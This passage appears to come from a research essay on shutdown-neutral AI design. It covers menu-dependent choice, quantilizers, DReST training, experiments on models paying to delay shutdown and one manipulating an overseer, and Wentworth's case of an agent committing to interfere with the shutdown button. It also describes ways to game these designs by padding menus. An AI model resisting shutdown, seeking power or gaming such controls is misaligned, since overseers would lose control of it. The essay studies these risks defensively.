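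Turner and Tadepalli show that every rule based only on the options' expected utilities has this tendency if the larger set contains relabelled copies of the smaller one. Having more options isn't enough. For example, two gambles with odds of 30 to 70 don't contain a copy of one certain outcome.

These rules can depend on the menu. For example, a rule that always picks the option with the second-highest utility will pick the 5 when the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. If the 10 is removed, it picks the 0, which breaks contraction consistency. Yet in the example with three outcomes, it picks a staying-on outcome four times out of six, as often as a maximizer does.

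The agent that declined access to C is harder to redirect. To test this claim, suppose the agent always picks its favourite from two plans and its second favourite from three. Suppose also that it judges the offer of access to C by comparing the plan it expects to end up with if it accepts with the one it expects if it declines. The table shows what the agent does under each possible ranking of the three plans.

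| Ranking, best first | Buys without access to C | Buys with access to C | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | Declines |
| A, C, B | A | C | Declines |
| B, A, C | B | A | Declines |
| B, C, A | B | C | Declines |
| C, A, B | A | A | Indifferent |
| C, B, A | B | B | Indifferent |

No ranking makes this agent accept, so the condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. The agent's choice depends on both how much it likes a plan and which menu the plan appears on. In this case, menu dependence reverses the tendency that Tarsney proved for expected-utility maximizers.

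The reversal depends on the larger menu adding few outcomes. Suppose the same agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among that outcome and nine others. (Tarsney likewise supposes that a surviving agent could get roughly the result of shutdown by doing nothing.) If it stays on, it will again pick its second favourite. It therefore prefers to shut down only if shutdown is its favourite outcome, which is true of one ranking in ten. It is indifferent if shutdown is its second favourite, and prefers to stay on in the other eight cases. If it breaks ties at random, it stays on 85% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent that always picks its favourite. With a hundred outcomes, the figures are 98.5% and 99.5%.

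The simple form of the condition still fails here, because swapping shutdown with the agent's second favourite produces only a tie. But most rankings favour staying on. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome. In this example, the menu effect gives the least protection against those agents.

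All these figures are shares of possible goals, not probabilities that a trained agent will have those goals. Thorstad makes this objection to a later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which treats every reward function that fits an agent's training as equally likely. But someone who has learned not to steal is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may not pursue something useful for its goals, since it may have other goals that conflict. An agent could also pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely give an agent everything it had before and more, and proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. These limits apply to menu-independent agents too,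 so they weaken the case for power-seeking more broadly than menu dependence does.

### How much protection menu dependence gives

Menu dependence alone gives little protection against power-seeking. It deters an agent from seeking power only if the agent foresees how a larger menu would change its choices, judges that menu by preferences that count the change as a loss, and considers the loss greater than the other benefits of having more options.

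The menu effects researchers have measured are also much smaller than this would require. If an agent with random goals foresaw reversals at the 3% rate that PrefGraph found in GPT-4o mini, and counted them as losses, its chance of accepting access to C would fall from about 67% to 64% or 65%.

If a menu effect persists whatever the reward is, as can happen when training penalizes an agent for departing from a reference policy, developers can't redirect the effect by changing the agent's goal. But such effects mostly decide between nearly tied options, and an option that opens up many valuable further options is unlikely to be nearly tied with the alternatives.

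Other menu effects make an agent seek options it will never buy. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to plan B when they are the only options, but buys B when the menu also includes D, which is slightly worse than B. Adding C, which is slightly worse than A, would cancel the effect of D and lead the agent to buy A. If the agent judges the result by its preference when only A and B are available, it will pay to have C on the menu. An agent with a fixed ranking that put A first would pay nothing for C.

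If we know nothing about an agent's menu effects, we have no general reason to expect them to make it less likely to seek power. Tarsney makes a similar argument about agents that care about their own actions as well as the results of those actions. Such an agent might be averse to seeking power, but without further information it is just as likely to be attracted to it.

Even arbitrary choices wouldn't make agents avoid power. Suppose an agent's pick from the menu of ten outcomes bore no relation to how it ranked them, but it could foresee the pick. The agent would prefer that pick to shutting down in half of cases, and would then stay on. Such an agent would also be nearly useless for any task with more than two options. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

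## How menu dependence could be built in and whether it would last

The menu effects that an agent happens to have give little protection against power-seeking, but a developer could build one in deliberately. Several proposed designs try to make agents safer by giving up a condition that an expected-utility maximizer satisfies. Some make the agent's choices depend on the menu, but the design with the most experimental support keeps Option Set Independence and gives up completeness, the condition that the agent ranks every pair of options.

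### Rules that refer to the menu

Suppose the purchasing agent can ask for three levels of access to the firm's cloud accounts: reading the bills, controlling one account, or controlling every account. More access makes its work easier, so without a rule it would take as much as it could get. The firm tells it never to take the most far-reaching option available. The agent then chooses only to read the bills when it is offered the two lower levels, but takes control of one account when it is offered all three.

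This breaks contraction consistency, because the agent chooses to take control of one account when offered the long menu but not when offered the short one. It also breaks Option Set Independence if we infer the agent's preferences from what it reliably chooses. It doesn't break completeness, because the agent ranks all the options on each menu.

The rule is easy to get around. Someone who wants the agent to control every account can add a fourth option, such as controlling every account and the payroll system. The third option is then no longer the most far-reaching, so the agent may take it. An agent that can propose its own options could add the fourth option itself.

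A fixed ranking often works better than a rule about the menu. The firm could tell the agent to take the option that gives the least access but is still enough for the task. The agent would then rank options first by whether they are enough and then by how little access they give, and adding options to the menu wouldn't change that order. A rule about the menu is useful mainly when the firm can't say in advance how much access is too much, but trusts whoever writes the menus to include an option that gives too much.

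### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of its options instead of always taking the best one. A base distribution assigns each option a probability. The agent ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top options that together hold a chosen fraction *q* of the base probability, and samples from those in proportion to their base probabilities.

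Consider an agent that chooses at random from the best half of a uniform base distribution over its options. If the options are A and B, and A is better, the agent always takes A. If we add one option worse than both, the best half covers all of A's probability and half of B's, so the agent takes A two times in three. If we add two such options, it takes A and B equally often.

The agent scores A above B on every menu. If those scores count as its preferences, it satisfies completeness and Option Set Independence. It violates contraction consistency, because it accepts B from four options but not from two, and regularity, because adding two bad options raises the probability that it chooses B from 0% to 50%. It also doesn't meet Thornley's assumption that an agent reliably avoids an action when it strictly prefers another.

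Taylor designed the quantilizer this way to limit harm that the utility function leaves out. On average, it causes at most 1/*q* times as much harm as drawing actions from the base distribution would. That is twice as much if it picks from the best half of actions, and a hundred times as much if it picks from the best 1%. The limit is much weaker on long tasks. An agent that separately picks from the best half at each of ten steps could cause up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the average harm.

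With a uniform base, anyone who can lengthen the menu can control the choice. Suppose a supplier lists plan B under 99 names next to a single plan A. The best 50 entries are A and 49 copies of B, so an agent that picks among them at random buys B 98% of the time. If the supplier instead lists A and B once each and adds 98 useless plans, the agent buys a useless one 96% of the time.

A better base distribution can prevent this. If the base is how often the firm's own staff would pick each plan, and they would never pick the useless ones, padding the menu with useless plans changes nothing. But the agent still inherits any menu effects in the base, as a trained model does from its reference policy. If staff split evenly between A and B, and A is better, the agent always takes A. If two worse plans are added and each attracts 10% of staff, leaving A and B with 40% each, the best half is all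 of A plus a quarter of B, and the agent takes B 20% of the time. A base that better resists padding also makes the quantilizer's choices depend less on the menu overall.

### Absolute priority for the shutdown instruction

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a design for shutdown that needs no menu dependence. The agent compares options first by whether they follow the person's shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. If the utility of obedience were simply added to the utility of the task, a valuable enough task could outweigh obedience.

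In this design, what the agent prefers depends on what the person says. After "shut down" it prefers to shut down, and after "don't shut down" it prefers to stay on. That is still menu-independent if the instruction counts as part of the description of each option. (Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but because people often can't compare the options that a machine asks them about.)

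This design gives up continuity, the condition that rules out one consideration being infinitely more important than another. Like the agent that pays a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, this one would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely. Almost every action could change that probability a little, so a strict version of the agent might rarely consider the task at all.

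### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes giving up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition known as POST. A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's states and actions until it shuts down. Here, an agent counts as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

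Suppose the purchasing agent could save the firm $50 or $30 before an early shutdown, and $90 or $10 before a late one. It always takes $50 over $30 and $90 over $10. But it chooses at random between an early $50 and a late $90, and between an early $50 and a late $10. No single set of utilities fits this pattern, because the late $90 and the late $10 would both need the same utility as the early $50, even though the agent always takes $90 over $10.

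These preferences are the same on every menu, so they satisfy Option Set Independence. The agent's choices can still violate beta, as they can with other incomplete preferences.

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between an early and a late shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because real agents seldom choose a length directly. They choose between lotteries in which either length could happen. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test prompt with such a choice. A model writing a speech for a mayor has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a draft that scores 4 out of 10, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time changing the chances to 30% and 70%, but the drafts would then score 3 and 8.

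Changing the chances raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so an agent that maximizes its score would do it. An agent with the preferences Thornley wants compares the lotteries separately for each trajectory length. Changing the chances makes the draft worse whether shutdown is early or late, so this agent leaves them alone. Thornley calls this Neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a worse outcome to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

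Deriving Neutrality from POST requires the further assumption that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will dislike giving something up to make one of them more likely. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent that did give something up to someone who freely decides to flip a coin and then pays to bias it. The step from Neutrality to allowing shutdown assumes that resisting always requires the agent to give something up. If blocking the button happened to improve the agent's work at every length, Neutrality would give it no reason to hold back. Thornley and colleagues describe their argument as plausible but somewhat speculative.

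### Letting past options constrain present choices

Agents with incomplete preferences can lose money in a series of trades. Suppose an agent has plan A and swaps it for plan B, which it doesn't rank against A. It then gets an offer to swap B back for A if it pays a $1 fee. If it doesn't rank A minus $1 against B either, it may accept and end up with plan A and one dollar less than it started with.

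In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule to prevent this, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable given what it can still reach. It discards any plan that was strictly worse than another of these plans when the agent faced an earlier decision. In the example, ending with A after paying a fee was worse from the start than keeping A, so the agent keeps B. The rule also stops the agent from missing gains it can foresee. If it knew it could swap A for B and then B for A plus a $1 rebate, it wouldn't just keep A.

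This rule resembles Thornley's ban on choosing anything worse than an option already turned down, but it applies to whole plans of action. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never ends up with a plan when it strictly prefers another available plan, provided that its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result also holds for agents uncertain about future events.

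The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that never had A for free might pay a fee for A rather than take B, while an agent that did have A for free would refuse. A tester who recorded only the present menu would see different choices from the same two options for no apparent reason. But the agent's preferences don't change, and the rule only settles choices that those preferences leave open. Like Thornley's ban, the rule needs a record of earlier offers.

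The table compares the five designs.

| Design | Condition it gives up | Does it keep Option Set Independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the most far-reaching option | Contraction consistency | No |
| Quantilizer | Contraction consistency | Yes, if its scores count as its preferences |
| Absolute priority for the shutdown instruction | Continuity | Yes, if the instruction is part of each option |
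| Preferences only between trajectories of the same length | Completeness | Yes |
| Petersen's rule | Completeness, and choosing only by what is still reachable | Yes |

### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues tested their proposal on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

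They group runs into series and reduce the reward for a length that the agent has already chosen often. On run *i* of a series, a coin of value *c* earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect on a run of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run eight times out of ten. On its eleventh run, λ's exponent is 8 − 5 = 3 for a long run and 2 − 5 = −3 for a short one, so the reward is multiplied by 0.73 if the run is long and by 1.37 if it is short. An agent that always pressed the button would earn less than 4% of the normal reward on the last run of a series of 64.

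The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward function, which they call DReST, is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible on a run of that length.

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, agents trained with DReST scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 and 0.94.

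The small gap in usefulness understates what the agents gave up. Thorstad points out that the later experiments also measure performance relative to the length the agent chose. In the main example, an agent that always presses the button and takes the better coin collects a value of 3 per run, while one that presses it half the time averages 2.5, or 17% less. Both get the maximum usefulness score. Thornley and colleagues defined usefulness this way because rewarding total coin value would also reward a preference for longer runs.

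Dividing by *m* is also difficult in practice, because developers of real agents won't know the most that an agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues tried leaving out the division, and neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin at one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin at the other. That is a fairly loose standard, because a split of 89% to 11% between the lengths has an entropy of about 0.5 bits.

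Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural networks. They trained agents on many grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on new grids. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. To the researchers' surprise, the DReST agents were also more useful on the new grids, scoring 0.74 with both algorithms, while the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64. The ordinary agents did better on the grids they had trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduced overfitting. If so, other ways of adding randomness might bring the same benefit.

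They then fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt described a job and offered a better and a worse result at each of two shutdown times, the default and a later one. Before training, Qwen chose the later shutdown with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with 79%. After training, both chose it with a probability within two percentage points of 50% on new kinds of job, and almost never chose the worse result at either time.

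The harder test used 500 prompts like the one about the mayor's speech. In these prompts, unlike the training prompts, shutdown is uncertain and the agent has to give something up to change the odds.

| | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
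| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The models had learned more than random choice, which would have moved both averages towards 50%. Qwen also behaved sensibly on control prompts. It was close to indifferent when changing the odds carried no penalty, and favoured changing them when that improved the work at both lengths. Llama tended to avoid changing the odds even then, so it had partly learned to avoid affecting shutdown at all. In an earlier version of the experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to stay on longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

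The trained models' safety would depend on how a developer runs them. If Qwen sampled its choices at the average rate of 30%, independently each time, it would pay to delay shutdown at least once in ten opportunities about 97% of the time. If it always took its most likely choice, it would almost never pay on prompts like these. But it would also stop choosing randomly between lengths, so by Thornley's definition it would have preferences between them.

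Nobody has yet reported adding decoys to these prompts. The training creates near-ties between lengths by design, so even a modest decoy effect could make the agent choose one length more often. The agent would still lack a preference by Thornley's definition, but someone who controlled the menu could influence how long the agent ran.

### Would incomplete preferences complete themselves?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have a reason to make those preferences complete. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they imagine sharing a pizza and changing the topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth likes anchovy least and Lorell likes it most, so as a pair they don't rank anchovy against the other two. They won't swap mushroom for anchovy, because Wentworth objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because Lorell objects.

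They could do better with a contract. Wentworth agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. If they set the probabilities of these swaps so that they get anchovy as often as before, then overall they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and the contract fills in the missing rankings. Wentworth and Lorell claim that any agent with preferences like the pair's could gain in the same way by committing itself in advance.

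Wentworth applies this to shutdown in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Suppose an agent has 200 runs. In 100, nobody has pressed the shutdown button and the work is going badly, and the agent could cause someone to press it. In the other 100, someone has pressed the button, but the agent could undo this and do good work. The agent doesn't rank runs with the button pressed against runs without, so at first it leaves the button alone. Then it commits to interfering 10% of the time in both cases. The button is still pressed in 100 runs, but in ten of the other 100 the work now goes well instead of badly. The agent prefers this result, and people have lost control of the button in 20 runs.

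The first of Thornley's two replies is that Wentworth and Lorell's agents lose out only because they consider each swap alone. An agent that looks ahead can refuse any series of trades that is worse than another available series, so it gets the pepperoni without completing its preferences. Wentworth objects that agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can estimate the chances of later offers and treat each current choice as a lottery.

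Thornley's other reply is that an agent trained under the proposal already strictly prefers not to resist shutdown, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that it could have spent on better work. Completing the agent's preferences would add preferences between options where it had none, but wouldn't reverse a strict preference it already had.

This holds only if the agent loses enough by interfering with the button. In the example with 200 runs, suppose that runs are short if someone presses the button and long otherwise. The commitment leaves the number of short runs unchanged and improves the average long run. An agent that compares results one length at a time would count that as a gain, unless the loss from interfering with the button outweighed the gain from ten better runs. Thornley assumes that some way of allowing shutdown always does better at the same lengths, which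 would rule this out. But that assumption is about the options available to the agent, and training can't guarantee that it holds.

Petersen replies that there are limits to how complete an agent's preferences could come to look. If an agent knows the decisions ahead of it, Petersen's rule lets it pick any plan that was acceptable at the start and then stick to it. A hungry and thirsty mule might likewise pick either hay or water and walk towards it. If it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it is going, but this doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water. For agents that meet decisions they hadn't imagined, Petersen sorts options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none from different groups. If there are no chance events, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least one option from each group, however many decisions it faces.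 If the agent ranks all trajectories of the same length, each length is one such group.

Wentworth objects that this moves the problem to the agent's initial choice of plan. If the agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the button and then sticks to it, it may stop people from pressing the button later, even though a different plan was also acceptable to it. This objection refutes Petersen's rule as a full account of safe shutdown, but not the narrower claim that agents can avoid losses without completing their preferences.

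### Further training, self-modification and customers

An agent that considers each offer separately never notices what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer or a training algorithm could still select those preferences based on the results they produce over many trades. This version of their argument matters most for the forecast, and Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

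Ordinary rewards would also weaken neutrality more directly. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a short job scoring 7 out of 10 or a long one scoring 10. Its developer then trains it on the score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 for departing from the neutral model. The reward gap of 0.3 adds 3 nats to the log-odds of the long job, so the optimal policy chooses it 95% of the time. A penalty of weight 1 would reduce this to 57%, but it would also limit what else the model can learn. A menu effect can survive this kind of training if it doesn't lower the reward, but neutrality does lower it whenever longer jobs score better.

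The developer could instead keep the DReST discount in every later stage. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies modify their planned training tasks to give agents clear ways to affect how long they run, such as stopping early or asking for more time. The agent must not remember its earlier runs, though, or it could earn the full reward by alternating between short and long runs without any randomness.

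Neutrality has an advantage here over more complex goals because the developer can observe a trajectory's length exactly, and so reward the right behaviour, and because the condition is simple enough that it may carry over well to new situations. Cullen and colleagues present this as a hypothesis they have yet to test.

A quantilizer is easier to preserve, because the developer can apply the random selection outside the model. But if the model also writes the list of options, training may teach it to fill the list with copies of the option it ranks highest. A random choice from the best half then always selects that option, so the agent is maximizing again.

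Incomplete preferences are vulnerable to self-modification. An agent that strictly prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, since without it the agent might later choose Y. But an agent that doesn't rank X and Y loses nothing by its own standards if it comes to prefer one of them. Thornley has called this a serious limitation. Developers could train the agent to value keeping its current preferences, but Thornley wouldn't want to rely on that. Thornley later argues that resolute choice already protects such an agent from money pumps, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences as a defence. Even so, this doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

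Customers may add to the pressure. In the example of the mayor's speech, the neutral agent has an expected score of 6.0 and its less scrupulous rival has 6.5. Cullen and colleagues designed all the prompts in that test so that delaying shutdown raises the expected score, so the behaviour they want always gives the customer a lower one. A firm might lose out in a similar way when its agent declines to spend a few dollars to keep its own server running until a job is finished. The firm could avoid much of this loss by managing the server itself, but it would have to know that it needed to.

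### Checks after each stage of training

A developer who relied on one of these designs would have to test it again after every stage of training, using some prompts that never appear in training, and compare the results with those from the previous stage. The usual test for menu effects would need these additions:

1. *Choices between lengths.* Measure how often the agent picks each length and whether it still picks the best result at that length. Use the same sampling settings as in deployment.
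2. *Improvements to one side.* Make the short job better, then the long one. Like the small discounts on the cloud plans, this separates incomplete preferences from indifference.
3. *Paying to affect shutdown.* Offer costly ways to hasten shutdown as well as delay it, since Cullen and colleagues' main test covered only delay. Include cases where changing the odds is free or improves the work.
4. *Padded menus.* Add decoys, useless options and copies of existing ones. For a rule against the most far-reaching option, add something more extreme.
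5. *Series of offers.* Test whether the agent pays to get back something it gave up, with and without a record of earlier offers. Also offer it commitments like the one in Wentworth's example, which leave the number of shutdowns unchanged but let the agent decide which runs they end.
6. *Changes to itself.* Let the agent edit its instructions or choose training data for a successor, and see whether the result still has the property.
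7. *Ordinary work.* Introduce shutdown into realistic tasks, so that the agent doesn't meet it only in obvious tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation.

The developer would also need far more prompts than the experiments have used. Passing 500 independent trials without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and at that rate an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could still fail several times a day.
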